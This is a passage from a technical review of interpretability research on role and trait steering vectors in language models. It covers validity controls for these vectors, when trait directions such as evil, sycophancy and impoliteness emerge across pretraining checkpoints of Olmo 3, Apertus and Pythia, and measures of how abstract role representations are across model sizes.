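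All these scores come from one judge model. One of the researchers compared 50 pairs of answers without knowing their conditions, had a preference in 49, and agreed with the judge on 38 of those. *Cool as a Cucumber*, a project page about models that role-play animals and objects, uses a measure that needs no judge. It takes replies written under a role prompt, removes the prompt, and measures how improbable the replies then are under the model. Adding the role vector restored most of the expected probabilities. Since this test doesn't require the model to write anything, it might also work on early checkpoints that can't yet produce fluent answers.

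Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological steering of large language models*, found that mean-difference vectors steered 11 of 14 models towards the Big Five personality traits better than prompts did. It is still unclear whether roles are harder to steer than traits, or whether two models are too few to tell.

### Why a readable role can be hard to steer

Llama's vectors pass nearly the same activation tests as Qwen's but barely change what Llama writes. None of the 103 combinations of layer and strength tried on Llama raised the average role score above the unsteered level, compared with 37 of 70 on Qwen.

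To check their code, the researchers used the same method to build a vector for answering in French. At its best strength, it made Qwen write clean, coherent French in 76.7% of answers. In Llama it shifted the language but garbled the text, and no answer passed at any strength. The fault is therefore not specific to roles, though the researchers revised the criterion for clean French after seeing some of Llama's output. Llama can be steered, since Chen and colleagues (2025) had already steered the same model with trait vectors. Their vectors contrast prompts that elicit a trait with prompts that suppress it, whereas the occupational vectors contrast a role with the default.

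A role can be read from activations if they differ from those of other roles in some consistent way, but steering works only if the later layers also respond to that difference. When Llama has a role prompt, every layer can attend to the words that assign the role. A steered Llama has no such words, only a vector added at layer 12. If the later layers take the role mainly from the prompt, the difference at layer 12 could be a by-product, perhaps a record of the kind of text written so far. It would then identify the lawyer role perfectly but do little to make Llama act as a lawyer. This is a conjecture that nobody has tested on these vectors.

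The timing of the steering may matter too. In *As X, Do Y*, Xu (2026) studied prompts that assign both a role and a task in three small instruction-tuned models. In early to middle layers, the role and the task contributed nearly separate vectors at the last token of the prompt and the first two tokens of the answer. Replacing the real activation with the sum of these vectors left the output almost unchanged. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues did not steer the prompt, so their vector missed the last prompt token and had no influence on the first token of the answer. They list steering on prompt tokens as future work.

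The size of the push needed also suggests that the vector doesn't carry everything a role prompt does. The prompt shifts the activations by only about a tenth of their typical length. If the vector carried the prompt's full effect, a push of that size should have been enough, but the strengths that worked were 0.3 of the typical length in Qwen and 0.5 in Llama, roughly three and five times the prompt's shift. Larger pushes also damage the text. Even at a strength of 0.2, Llama's mean coherence at temperature 1 fell from 96.0 to 85.7.

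The direction shared by all six roles is the largest part of the vector, but it has less effect than the smaller role-specific remainder. The shared direction raised success in Qwen by 4.4 points when injected alone, while the remainder raised it by 16.9. A long, stable vector can therefore consist mostly of something other than the role.

Sampedro Mazon and colleagues report conflicting findings on whether activations alone can predict which vectors will steer. Braun and colleagues (2025) found that well-separated directions steer better, while Bas and Novak (2025) found that separation does not predict success. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that separation does predict success. Averages can also hide differences between inputs. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), Tan and colleagues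 (2024) showed that one vector can work on some inputs and fail or even have the opposite effect on others.

The Llama result makes the late-expression account harder to test. Under that account, the assistant role should be easy to read but weak at steering before post-training. Llama's lawyer and cashier vectors show the same pattern even though Llama has been post-trained. Weak steering in a base model would therefore be little evidence for the account unless a simpler vector, such as one for French, can steer that model at the same layers.

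### Role vectors from other recipes

*Designing Role Vectors to Improve LLM Inference Behaviour* (Potertì, Seveso and Mercorio, 2025) built an earlier set of role vectors without matched questions, covering 29 roles in seven instruction-tuned models. For the chemist, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote 128 short requests that a chemist would be likely to make. The chemist vector is the average activation on these requests minus the average on 128 general requests. The model under study reads a chemist's requests but never plays a chemist, so the vector may represent chemistry, or a user who is a chemist, and contain nothing about how a chemist would answer.

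They evaluated the vectors on 2,457 multiple-choice exam questions. For each role, they chose the layer and token position that scored best on questions from the matching field, then reported the score on those same questions. With so many combinations to choose from, some will score well by luck. In Qwen-7B, the lawyer's vector improved accuracy on law from 0.54 to 0.56, or about four questions in 200. The gains in mathematics look larger, but they start from an accuracy of 0.24, which is no better than guessing among four answers. The mathematician's vector raised that accuracy by a quarter at the higher of two strengths, but the electronics technician's vector raised it by just as much, and the geneticist's by a fifth.

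Potertì and colleagues also tested what the vectors represent by adding each one while asking the model what a diamond symbol represents. With the chemist's vector, Llama 3.1 8B gave a muddled reply about a "non-chemical radical", which it described as a small molecule or functional group that stands for a chemical structure. Claude judged that 16% of the vectors that improved accuracy in their field pointed to the intended role. The share was 17% for the smaller Gemma 2 model and 30% for the larger one. These figures are generous because the judge only had to find content relevant to the role's domain, and talk of molecules meets that standard whether or not the speaker is a chemist. Potertì and colleagues argue that the method often captures a concept without being able to name it, which would make 16% an underestimate.

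Exam accuracy may be the wrong measure of a role, because a nurse and a judge who know the same facts would get the same score. In *Role-Sensitive Neurons*, Huang, Hsu and colleagues let models abstain from exam questions and found that role prompts mainly changed how often the models abstained, not their knowledge.

In *Role Steering of Language Models for Social Simulations*, Song, Parwani and colleagues (2026) steered Olmo 3 7B Instruct, a model closer to the checkpoint suites, towards 275 roles. They asked it 228 questions not tied to any role, at four steering strengths, and had GPT-4.1-mini score how well the answers fitted a profile of the role. Answers steered with role vectors averaged 63.2, against 41.1 for a control that steers along the Assistant Axis. Some of that gap may come from damaged text, because the control's vocabulary became much less varied at high strengths.

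Most roles improved as steering grew stronger, but 38 of the 275 got worse on all six dimensions that the judge scored. Song and colleagues conclude that people building social simulations should choose a strength for each role separately. A decline might mean that the vector represents its role poorly, or that it represents the role well but was applied too strongly. The role-specific effect also varied widely among the six occupations, from 3.3 to 50.0 points at a single strength in Qwen. Researchers who tracked only one or two roles across checkpoints could mistake such differences between roles for an effect of training.

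### Threats and their controls

The table lists ways in which a judge vector could mislead and a control for each.

| What may be going on instead | Control | Result that would favour a role |
|---|---|---|
| The vector encodes legal topics | Give every role the same questions and subtract the default answer to each | Vectors from legal and non-legal questions agree |
| It encodes role words, such as "court" or "as a judge" | Drop answers that name the role; run one fixed text under several role prompts | The vector keeps its direction |
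| It encodes fluency, length or confidence | Score steered answers on other roles' rubrics; compare answers of equal length | Only the judge's score rises |
| A probe has memorised its examples | Shuffle the role labels and train it again | Accuracy falls to chance |
| The texts differ in wording, and any network would pass this on | Repeat the measurement on an untrained network | The trained network does clearly better |
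| Any push of that size changes the output | Add random directions of the same length | They have little effect |
| The model never uses the information | Ablate the direction while the role prompt is in place | The role weakens and other abilities survive |
| Steering acts through an unusual route | Steer at the natural size, and ablate as well | Both change the role |

Sampedro Mazon and colleagues used matched questions, scoring across roles, and random directions, but not shuffled labels, an untrained network, or ablation. They also partly addressed the role-word problem. About a quarter of Llama's prompted answers include the role's name, in phrases such as "As a corporate M&A lawyer". Vectors rebuilt without those answers still matched their own roles every time, although the lawyer's average shifted, to a cosine similarity of 0.945 with the original. Dropping those answers removes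 the job title but not the rest of a lawyer's vocabulary, so running one fixed text under several role prompts is the stricter test.

Testing with shuffled labels matters because activations have so many dimensions. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can split up to 4,097 points in any way, unless the points are specially aligned. A linear probe trained on a few hundred answers will therefore fit even random labels perfectly. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed control tasks to catch this problem. Testing on new answers helps only if the split keeps all the answers to each question together, in either the training set or the test set. For a mean-difference vector, one can shuffle the labels a thousand times, rebuild the vector each time, and check whether the real vector separates new answers better than nearly all of the shuffled ones.

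The untrained network is the most important control for determining when a role representation appears in training. Even random weights give different words different activations, so a text full of "plaintiff" and "bail" will produce different activations from a nurse's notes before any training. Pythia includes a step 0 checkpoint, which makes this control easy to run. If a probe for the judge role scores 70% at step 0, a score of 72% at step 1,000 is weak evidence that the model has learned to represent a judge, even though both scores are well above chance.

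Ablation removes a direction from the activations instead of adding it. With **r** as the role vector scaled to length 1, the operation is

**h** ← **h** − (**r** · **h**) **r**

In the earlier toy case, the judge's activation was (2, 1, 0), the default was (1, 1, 1) and the role vector was (1, 0, −1). Ablating the role vector from the judge's activation gives (1, 1, 1), the default. If a real model with a judge prompt still sounded like a judge after the same ablation, it would not need this direction to play the role, however well a probe could read that direction.

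But damage from ablation is evidence that a vector measures a role only if the damage is specific to that role. When Potertì and colleagues ablated the teacher's direction in Qwen-7B, accuracy in medicine fell from 0.62 to about 0.22, and seven of the eight fields lost between 41 and 67% of their accuracy. The model evidently needed the direction to answer exam questions in general, not to teach. Removing the mathematician's direction barely changed accuracy, even in mathematics.

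Successful steering alone can't show that a model normally uses a direction. Makelov and colleagues (2024) warn that an intervention can work through a pathway the model doesn't ordinarily use. This is a real possibility for the occupational vectors, because they had to be added at three times their natural size, which puts the network in a state that no role prompt produces. A combined test would add the judge vector at its natural size to a model without a role prompt and ablate it from a model with one. If adding the vector made the model ask about witnesses and ablating it made the model stop, it would be much less likely that the steering worked through an unusual pathway.

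## When role and trait directions appear during pretraining

The most direct evidence on when these directions appear concerns traits rather than roles. Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous directions at 17 points in the training of Olmo 3 7B, and found three of the four after about 0.2% of pretraining. Role directions could appear later, because a network could learn to write cruel sentences well before it could distinguish a judge's conduct from a nurse's.

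### Seventeen checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B

The checkpoints run from 4.2 billion tokens to the finished base model at 6.1 trillion. Ten of them fall in the first 126 billion tokens, because Moskvoretskii and colleagues expected most of the change to come early.

Every prompt describes a man called Alex and then a situation, and the model continues the text. For impoliteness, Alex has no patience with pleasantries in one description and is warm and attentive in its opposite. In the situation, for example, someone who has missed a basic point asks him to explain it again. Five descriptions and 20 situations make 100 prompts per trait, and the model writes ten continuations of each, with a limit of 64 tokens. GPT-4.1-mini scores the continuations, and only those above 50 on both coherence and the intended behaviour count towards the vector.

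To test a vector, the researchers add it to the checkpoint it came from while the model continues 20 other situations that say nothing about Alex's character. They measure the effect as the rise in the average trait score. For all Olmo 3 base checkpoints, they add the vector at layer 16 with a strength of half the typical activation length, except for humour, where they use layer 20 and 0.3 of that length. Two people checked the judge, and each agreed with it in 91% of comparisons, but these were easy because each paired a score below 20 with one above 70.

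### The first usable vectors

At 4.2 billion tokens the model's text was too incoherent to yield any vector. At 8.4 billion it wrote coherent continuations of the evil and humorous prompts, but they didn't show those traits, and its continuations of the other prompts were still incoherent. Vectors for three traits could be extracted at 12.6 billion tokens, and all three changed the model's behaviour. The table also applies a stricter rule to the same results, listing when each trait began to pass the test at every later checkpoint.

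| Trait | First vector | First effect with *p* < 0.05 | Start of an unbroken run of such effects | Effect in the finished base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 12.6B tokens | 12.6B (+9.7 points) | 29.4B | +16.5 |
| Sycophantic | 12.6B | 12.6B (+12.1) | 126B | +16.2 |
| Impolite | 12.6B | 12.6B (+16.9) | 12.6B | +38.1 |
| Humorous | 21.0B | 29.4B (+2.0) | 2.97T | +5.3 |

All four traits appear within the first 30 billion tokens under the looser rule, but humour doesn't appear until halfway through pretraining under the stricter one. Only impoliteness has the same onset under both. The stricter rule can reject a real effect because of noise. The evil vector, for example, passed at one checkpoint with an effect of 9.7 points and failed at the next, at 21.0 billion tokens, with 8.7. The looser rule can count noise as an onset. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested humour at 13 base checkpoints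 without correcting the *p*-values for the number of tests. If humour vectors did nothing, there would still be about a 31% chance that at least one of 13 independent tests gave a *p*-value of 0.028 or lower, the value found at the humour onset at 29.4 billion tokens.

The effects seem to depend on the particular vectors. At five checkpoints, the researchers replaced each vector first with a random direction of the same size, then with a vector built from the same continuations after flipping each label with probability one half. Both substitutes left the trait scores near zero, except for sycophancy, which they lowered. The real vectors had effects three to ten times as large.

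The early vectors' effect on the text is less clear. Moskvoretskii and colleagues print some continuations from the checkpoint at 21.0 billion tokens. One prompt is about how Alex would deal with business competitors. Without steering, the model writes that he would make things nobody else could make. With the evil vector, it writes that he concludes he has to kill them, and does, which plainly shows the trait. But in one sycophancy example, Alex's manager asks whether a bad new process is an improvement, and the steered text describes Alex's clients smiling at him and loving him. In another, people tell Alex that he has the greatest potential for achievement. The judge gave these 79 and 77 points for sycophancy, although Alex receives the praise and flatters nobody. One of the impolite examples scores 82, but its rudest line comes from another character, Sam.

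These few examples may not be typical, but they suggest that at this stage the vectors change the tone of a passage more than the behavior of a particular person in it. This may be good enough for a trait, but it would not be for a role, because a role depends on what the person does. A judge, for example, has to pass the sentence, not receive it as a defendant would.

### What the date rules out

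The first checkpoint that passes a sound test gives an upper bound on when a representation emerged, though Moskvoretskii and colleagues describe their dates as lower bounds. The representation can't have emerged later than that checkpoint, but it could have emerged earlier, and they note that earlier checkpoints may hold weaker precursors that their method would miss.

A network that could tell cruel text from kind text would still fail the coherence filter if it could not yet write a readable sentence. The failures at 4.2 billion tokens are therefore uninformative about what the network represents. The failures at 8.4 billion tokens are slightly more informative for evil and humour, because the text was coherent by then but still lacked the trait. However, they show only that the network did not express the trait, which it might still have represented.

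The filter also means that a vector can exist only once the model expresses the trait when a prompt calls for it, so this method could never find a representation that came before its expression. The late expression account predicts exactly that order, with a role becoming readable before it has much influence on the output. The early dates fit this account and the others equally well, because all the accounts place ordinary traits and roles in pretraining.

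### Shares of training and numbers of tokens

The paper gives the onset as 0.22% of pretraining, or 13 billion tokens (12.6 billion rounded up) out of 5.93 trillion. The same number of tokens would be about 4% of a Pythia run. The table converts both ways.

| | Olmo 3 7B (5.93T tokens) | Pythia (about 300B) | Apertus 8B (15T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.6B tokens, as a share of the run | 0.21% | 4.2% | 0.08% |
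| 0.22% of the run, in tokens | 13B | 0.66B | 33B |
| 210B tokens (first Apertus checkpoint), as a share of the run | 3.5% | 70% | 1.4% |

Trait directions are unlikely to always appear after 0.22% of training. In a Pythia model, that would be after 0.66 billion tokens, or about 315 steps. Bayazit and colleagues found that the 1B Pythia model chooses verb forms that agree with their subjects little better than chance at 128 million tokens, and doesn't get over 90% right until about 4 billion. At 0.66 billion, it would still be learning subject-verb agreement.

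Tokens are a better unit than share of training for timing an early event. If two runs train the same model on the same data, but one is planned to last 300 billion tokens and the other 6 trillion, both will have processed identical text after 12.6 billion tokens. They will differ only in how far their learning rates have moved along their schedules. The first run will be 4% done and the second 0.2%, but that gap reflects their training budgets and almost nothing about the networks. Share of training makes more sense for events tied to the end of the schedule, such as the final fall in the learning rate.

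Different models trained on the same number of tokens aren't equivalent either. A 7B model does roughly seven times as much computation per token as a 1B model, and a model learns different things from a billion tokens of the Pile than from a billion tokens of newer web text. The prediction that a Pythia model would have an impolite vector by 12.6 billion tokens could easily be wrong, but testing it would take little compute. Pythia has a checkpoint at exactly that count, step 6,000, and 16 earlier ones, including the untrained network, compared with the two that Moskvoretskii and colleagues had.

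### How far the directions move

At the first usable checkpoint, a trait vector has a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the vector for the same trait at the end of pretraining. The similarity rises during training, fastest early on. The evil and impolite vectors move in parallel, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that their representations may be intertwined.

How far a cosine of 0.3 exceeds chance depends on how many dimensions the activations vary in. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of magnitude 1/√4096, or about 0.016, so 0.3 is about 19 times the typical chance value. This baseline is too low, because a language model's activations vary mostly along a few directions, and the difference between any two sets of texts is likely to lie along them. If nearly all the variation were spread evenly over 50 dimensions, the typical chance cosine would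 be 1/√50, or about 0.14, and 0.3 would be only about twice that.

A fairer baseline is the cosine between the vectors that the shuffled-label control produces at the two checkpoints. Any uneven spread in the activations also affects these vectors, so if the cosine between the real-label vectors is higher than nearly all the shuffled ones, that would mean the trait itself makes the directions at the two checkpoints similar.

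Two other comparisons in the study help put the cosine of 0.3 in context. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash replaced GPT-4.1-mini as the judge that filters the continuations, each trait's new vector had a cosine of at least 0.93 with the old one. When the researchers elicited evil at the same checkpoint through dialogue or a story instead of a character description, the cosines fell below 0.5. So nearly six trillion tokens of training separate two trait vectors not much more than a change in prompt format does.

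A cosine of 0.3 means that only 9% of the early vector's squared length (0.3² = 0.09) lies along the final direction. The rest might point elsewhere for at least three reasons. The network may have changed what it treats as evil. It may have kept the same distinction but moved it to other coordinates, which later layers have learned to use. Or the early vector may be a noisy estimate, since so little of the early text survives the filter. Noise is the easiest of these to quantify. Suppose two independent repetitions of the early extraction gave vectors with a cosine of 0.5. Each would then have a cosine of about √0.5, or 0.71, with the direction that unlimited data would give. If the final vector has little noise of its own, the measured 0.3 would correspond to a true cosine of about 0.3/0.71, or 0.42.

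#### Changing facets

Moskvoretskii and colleagues checked whether the meaning of the traits changed during training by classifying the continuations used to compute two of the vectors. For evil, they used the psychologist Roy Baumeister's four roots: harm as a means to an end, in response to wounded pride, for an ideal, and for pleasure. For sycophancy, they distinguished validating someone's feelings, being indirect about a problem, and accepting a false premise. The mixture stayed broadly stable, although harm for pleasure grew early in training and indirectness declined throughout. Harm for pride or ideals was rare at every checkpoint.

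The paper connects these shifts to the movement of the vectors, but there is a simpler explanation for the growth of sadism. In the one evil description that the paper prints in full, Alex is satisfied by the pain he causes, which is almost the definition of sadism. A network that got better at following descriptions would write more sadism even if its representation of evil had not changed. Some of the labels are also unreliable. People checked them on only a few dozen cases, in which the judge found all six instances of sadism but only four of the seven instances of harm for an ideal.

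#### Descriptions, dialogues and stories

The comparison of prompt forms covers the evil trait in the finished base model. In the dialogue form, the prompt ends with a friend's question and the label "Alex:", and the model supplies his reply. In the narrative form, the model reads a few examples and then continues a story. Vectors from each form steered text in the other forms. Averaged over all three kinds of test, the description vector raised the evil score by 12.8 points, the narrative vector by 12.2 and the dialogue vector by 9.9. The smallest increase was 3.7 points (*p* = 0.064), from the dialogue vector applied to stories. The ranking of the vectors is unreliable, because the dialogue vector had the highest average when DeepSeek was the judge throughout.

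The vectors produced somewhat different villains. Those from the description vector were more often driven by wounded pride, and those from the dialogue vector more often by ideals and hardly ever by sadism. This matters for roles because pretraining text most often marks who occupies a role through dialogue with speaker labels. A judge vector built from transcripts and one built from character descriptions could both work and still have a cosine below 0.5. They might also first be detected at different checkpoints simply because one format yields more usable text. In the trait data, 72% of the description pairs passed the filter, against 28% for stories and 14% for dialogue, so a trait that was just detectable through descriptions at an early checkpoint could be undetectable through dialogue.

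### Early vectors in post-trained models

Moskvoretskii and colleagues then added the vectors from pretraining to the SFT, DPO and final Instruct versions of Olmo 3 7B, retuning the layer and strength for these models. The table gives the effect of each trait's earliest vector, followed by that of the vector from the finished base model. An asterisk marks *p* < 0.05.

| Trait | SFT model | DPO model | Final Instruct model |
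|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | +1.1, then +24.0* | +0.01*, then +12.6* | +0.1*, then +11.3* |
| Sycophantic | +3.2, then +9.8* | +4.3*, then +7.7* | +4.7*, then +7.1* |
| Impolite | +2.6, then +20.0* | +0.1, then +10.3* | +0.8, then +9.6* |
| Humorous | +0.04, then +6.4* | +0.2, then +3.2* | +0.2, then +1.2* |

The paper concludes that vectors formed within 0.22% of pretraining remain effective for steering the post-trained models. This holds up well for sycophancy, where the earliest vector has two thirds of the final one's effect on the Instruct model. For evil, the effect is statistically significant but too small for a reader to notice. A rise of a tenth of a point on a 100-point scale can reach *p* < 0.001, presumably because the unsteered Instruct model almost never scores above zero. For impoliteness, no vector from before 2.97 trillion tokens had a reliable effect on the Instruct model.

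Cosine similarity does not predict this pattern. If a vector's steering effect were proportional to its cosine similarity with the final vector, an early vector with a cosine of 0.3 would have about 0.3 of the final vector's effect, or 3.4 points for evil and 2.1 for sycophancy. The actual effects are 0.1 and 4.7 points.

Vectors from late in pretraining transfer much better, though not perfectly. The Instruct model's own vectors move it by 19.4 points for evil, 20.1 for sycophancy, 20.6 for impoliteness and 8.6 for humour, each well above the effect of the finished base model's vector. The comparison is rough because the researchers didn't always use the same layer and strength. The table also shows the suppression at the DPO stage. The base model's evil and impolite vectors lose about half their effect between the SFT and DPO models, and little more after that.

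### Apertus 8B

Repeating the experiment on Apertus can't confirm the early date, because the first available checkpoint is at 210 billion tokens, 17 times as many as Olmo 3 had seen when steering first worked. At that checkpoint, the evil and impolite vectors already steered the model they came from, by 10.9 and 22.9 points. The sycophancy vector first did so with *p* < 0.05 at 630 billion tokens. Moskvoretskii and colleagues describe Apertus as easier to steer towards humour than Olmo 3, but their checkpoint tables for Apertus don't include humour.

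The directions moved less over training than in Olmo 3, as expected, since the measurements start much later. Sadism again grew, but indirectness did not decline. The curve for evil combines two strengths. The researchers used 0.2 for checkpoints up to 4.2 trillion tokens, because 0.5 made the early ones incoherent, and 0.5 for the rest.

The timing of impoliteness seems to match better across models when measured in tokens than as a share of training. In Apertus, the effect of base-model vectors on the Instruct model jumps from 8.7 to 29.4 points between 2.10 and 2.94 trillion tokens, or 14 to 20% of the run. In Olmo 3, the first reliable effect appears between 1.25 and 2.97 trillion tokens, or 21 to 50% of the run. The token ranges overlap, while the percentage ranges don't quite meet. The evidence is limited to one trait in two models with widely spaced checkpoints.

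### Dating without generated text

A probe can be used before a network is fluent because it reads the network's activations on existing text. In *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes at 360 checkpoints of a 7B model from LLM360, a project that publishes whole training runs. The probes used the activation at the last token to make distinctions such as true from false statements, toxic from harmless ones, and stereotyped from unstereotyped ones. Accuracy rose in the first part of training and then fluctuated, and it was highest in the middle layers. They also took a truthfulness vector from the checkpoint halfway through pretraining and added it to the chat model's activations. This raised the share of answers rated truthful from 39% to 73%, compared with 70% for the chat model's own vector.

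These are properties of statements, not speakers, though toxicity comes close to a trait. The dates may also be too early. Qian and colleagues split their examples at random, so answers to the same question could land in both the training and test sets, and a probe could succeed partly by recognising the question.

She, Li and colleagues (2025) report very different timing in *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* They steered CrystalCoder, another LLM360 model, towards six emotions. Steering towards anger had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, and then worked sharply better. Steering towards fear began to work at a similar stage, while steering towards sadness, surprise and disgust began to work later and remained weak. The model could write angrily when prompted to well before steering could make it do so.

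Differences in method probably explain much of the gap between finding a direction for habitual rudeness after 0.2% of training and one for anger after 68%. Emotions are not traits, but it would be odd for a network to acquire the two directions so far apart. She et al. used a fixed scaling factor of 40 at every checkpoint, without the adjustment for activation length that Moskvoretskii et al. made. They also looked for the direction along which the differences between angry and other prompts varied most, which early in training was mostly noise. A difference of averages, which uses the labels directly, can pick up a weaker signal. Finally, She et al. gave each checkpoint some training on dialogue before testing it, so their results are about lightly post-trained models.

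Part of the gap may be real, because steering can fail on a concept the network represents. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that a small nonlinear probe could read five families of factual concepts from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, but that none lined up with the model's output at that layer and steering there had no effect. If early checkpoints are often in this state, steering dates every concept later than probing does, and the size of the delay would be evidence for late expression.

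#### Features that matter at one checkpoint and not another

A probe has the opposite weakness, since it may read information that the network never uses. Bayazit and colleagues avoid both problems for grammar. They use a crosscoder, a small network that describes the activations of two or three checkpoints with one shared list of 16,384 features. Each checkpoint *c* has its own encoding and decoding weights, but the feature activations **f** are common to all:

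**f** = ReLU(Σ *W*enc(*c*) **x**(*c*) + **b**enc),  **x̂**(*c*) = *W*dec(*c*) **f** + **b**dec(*c*)

Training makes each reconstruction **x̂**(*c*) close to the real activation **x**(*c*) while keeping few features active at a time. Because the checkpoints share one list of features, researchers can check whether feature 7,489 at one billion tokens is still there at 286 billion. Separate lists would not identify the same feature across checkpoints.

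They then measure how much a feature matters. Take the beginning "The farmer" and let *m* be the log-probability of the wrong continuation, "are", minus that of the right one, "is". The feature's indirect effect (IE) is the change in *m* when one sets the feature to zero. The relative indirect effect compares two checkpoints:

RelIE = |IE₂| / (|IE₁| + |IE₂|)

If removing a feature raises *m* by 0.2 at the first checkpoint and by 0.6 at the second, RelIE is 0.75. Bayazit and colleagues assign features with a RelIE above 0.7 to the later checkpoint and those below 0.3 to the earlier one, and treat the rest as shared. With three checkpoints, RelIE becomes three shares that add up to 1. The researchers estimate the effects from gradients to save time. When they removed the top features one at a time, the ratios of the measured effects correlated with RelIE at about 0.95.

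The study uses checkpoints where agreement accuracy or the activations changed abruptly: 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens for Pythia-1B; 2 billion, 4 billion, 33 billion and 3 trillion for OLMo-1B; and 550 million, 6 billion, 55 billion and 341 billion for the multilingual BLOOM-1B. In Pythia, the early features respond to particular words or endings, such as the noun "woman" or words in "-ists". A feature for plural nouns that refer to people appears by 4 billion tokens, with shares of 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30 at 1, 4 and 286 billion. A feature for nouns derived from verbs, like "reaction", hardly matters before the last checkpoint, long after agreement accuracy levelled off at 4 billion. Trait vectors in Olmo 3 similarly keep changing direction long after they can first steer the model.

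RelIE can date a feature only to one of the chosen checkpoints, and the gap between 33 billion and 3 trillion tokens is wide. It ignores the sign of a feature's effect, so a feature that hurt at first and helped later would look shared between checkpoints. It also shows when a feature matters for one task, not when it first formed. To apply RelIE to a role, the task could use a fixed sentence under two speaker labels, with *m* comparing the next word a judge would use with the one a nurse would use. This test would not require the model to write fluent text, and unlike a probe, it would register only what affects the prediction.

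### Job titles and the missing study of roles

A few of these grammatical features look at first like roles. Pythia-1B has one for plural nouns naming artistic professions, which already matters at 1 billion tokens. OLMo-1B has one for plural nouns naming people's jobs or attributes, which doesn't matter at 4 billion tokens but matters equally at 33 billion and 3 trillion. BLOOM-1B has one for occupations and social positions, such as researchers, engineers and physicians, which matters at both 6 billion and 55 billion tokens.

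All of these features respond to words about people in a role. A feature for job titles would fire on "the nurses" in a judge's ruling but not on a page of a nurse's own notes that never used the word. Bayazit and colleagues also chose these features for their part in subject-verb agreement. They suspect that a feature for the concept of a boss, which BLOOM uses across several languages, ranks so high because the noun is common in their test sentences. The dates therefore mark when job-title features begin to help the network choose a verb form. A network presumably has to learn the word "judge" before it can learn to write as one, but these results don't show how long the second step takes.

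A limited search found no study that uses pretraining checkpoints to determine when a model begins to represent an occupational role, such as judge, or a conversational role, such as user. The closest work is about personas, defined in a way that partly excludes roles. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* defines a persona as whatever stays constant across one speaker's documents, such as traits, values and style, and uses persona and situation together to predict what the speaker does. When a nurse argues about football on a forum after her shift, her persona stays the same although she is no longer acting as a nurse. Under this definition, much of the role belongs to the situation, so a search for what persists across all her writing would average out the role.

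## Whether larger models hold more abstract and robust roles

Testing whether larger models have more abstract or robust role representations requires measures that don't rise just because a model is more capable in general. A large model usually plays a nurse more convincingly than a small one, but this may be because it knows more about nursing, follows instructions better or writes better prose, none of which requires a better representation of the role.

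### An abstraction score

A role representation is abstract to the degree that it still works when the words, topics and format of the text change. Suppose a classifier learns from a model's activations to tell judges from nurses in dialogue. Its accuracy on new dialogue is the within-context accuracy, and its accuracy on letters or fables is the cross-context accuracy. The abstraction score is the fraction of above-chance accuracy that survives the move:

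abstraction = (cross-context accuracy − chance) / (within-context accuracy − chance)

In an invented example with two equally common roles, chance accuracy is 0.50. In the smaller model, the classifier gets 0.90 on new dialogue and 0.60 on letters, so the score is 0.10/0.40, or 0.25. In the larger model, it gets 0.92 and 0.85, so the score is 0.35/0.42, or 0.83. The classifier therefore relies mostly on features specific to dialogue in the smaller model, and mostly on features that carry over to letters in the larger one. Testing only on dialogue would hide this and suggest that size hardly matters, because the accuracies there differ by only two points.

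The ratio is unreliable when the within-context accuracy is close to chance. A classifier with accuracies of 0.55 and 0.54 would score 0.80 despite barely working. With 200 test texts, each of those accuracies has a standard error of about 0.035, so the true ratio could be almost anything. Researchers should publish both accuracies and compute the score only where the classifier clearly beats chance in its own context. The validity controls for role vectors apply here too, because a detector of legal words would transfer to any letter that mentions a court.

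A role is robust if its representation holds up under changes in prompt wording, conversation length and random seed. Researchers can measure this in much the same way as abstraction. They can build the judge vector from one wording of the instruction and test it under others, or compare accuracy at the first turn with accuracy at the thirtieth. If chance is 0.50, a fall from 0.90 to 0.70 would mean that half of the above-chance accuracy is left. They can also repeat the measurement with new sampling seeds and, where a suite offers them, on models trained from new random seeds. A role could be abstract without being robust if its vector worked in letters and fables but weakened ten turns into a conversation.

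Accuracy is a better basis for these comparisons than cosine similarity, because the cosine expected by chance depends on a model's width, the number of dimensions in its residual stream. This chance value falls from about 0.044 in the smallest Pythia model to 0.014 in the largest.

The evidence on robustness and model size is behavioural. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) compares models that have an assigned persona with the same models without one, over long conversations. Within a family, the gap between their scores tends to be smaller in larger models, though it remains significant even in the largest. This could be because larger models keep more of their general ability while in character, or because the persona influences them less. The size of the gap is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

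### Seventy-five roles at two sizes

In *The Granularity Axis*, Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured role representations directly in two sizes of each of two model families. They asked whether models arrange social roles by scale, from a private individual to an official who acts for a nation. Their 75 roles fall into five levels of 15 each: individual (such as a worried parent), group (a community organiser), organisation (a hospital administrator), institution (a central bank governor), and nation or international body (the president of the World Bank).

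Each model answered the same 240 questions in every role under five wordings of the role prompt, which makes 90,000 answers per model. The researchers averaged the activations over the tokens of each answer, and then over all the answers for a role, to get one average **v** per role. The Granularity Axis is the difference between the large-scale and small-scale roles:

**g** = mean **v**(levels 4 and 5) − mean **v**(levels 1 and 2)

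The axis is constructed without level 3, so level 3's position on it is a partial check on the result. In all four models, the average position along the axis rises with each level, including level 3, although levels 4 and 5 are close together.

The researchers then compared this axis with the first principal component of the 75 averages, which is computed without labels. It is the line along which the averages, as points in activation space, spread out most. Its share of variance is the fraction of the total spread that lies along it. The effective rank estimates how many directions the spread occupies. It is 1 if all the points lie on a line and *k* if they spread equally in *k* directions.

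| Model | Layer | Cosine between the axis and the first component | First component's share of variance | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 18 of 36 | 0.972 | 52.6% | 3.39 |
| Qwen3 32B | 32 of 64 | 0.981 | 46.0% | 4.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18 of 32 | 0.960 | 42.5% | 5.03 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 45 of 80 | 0.963 | 31.2% | 8.56 |

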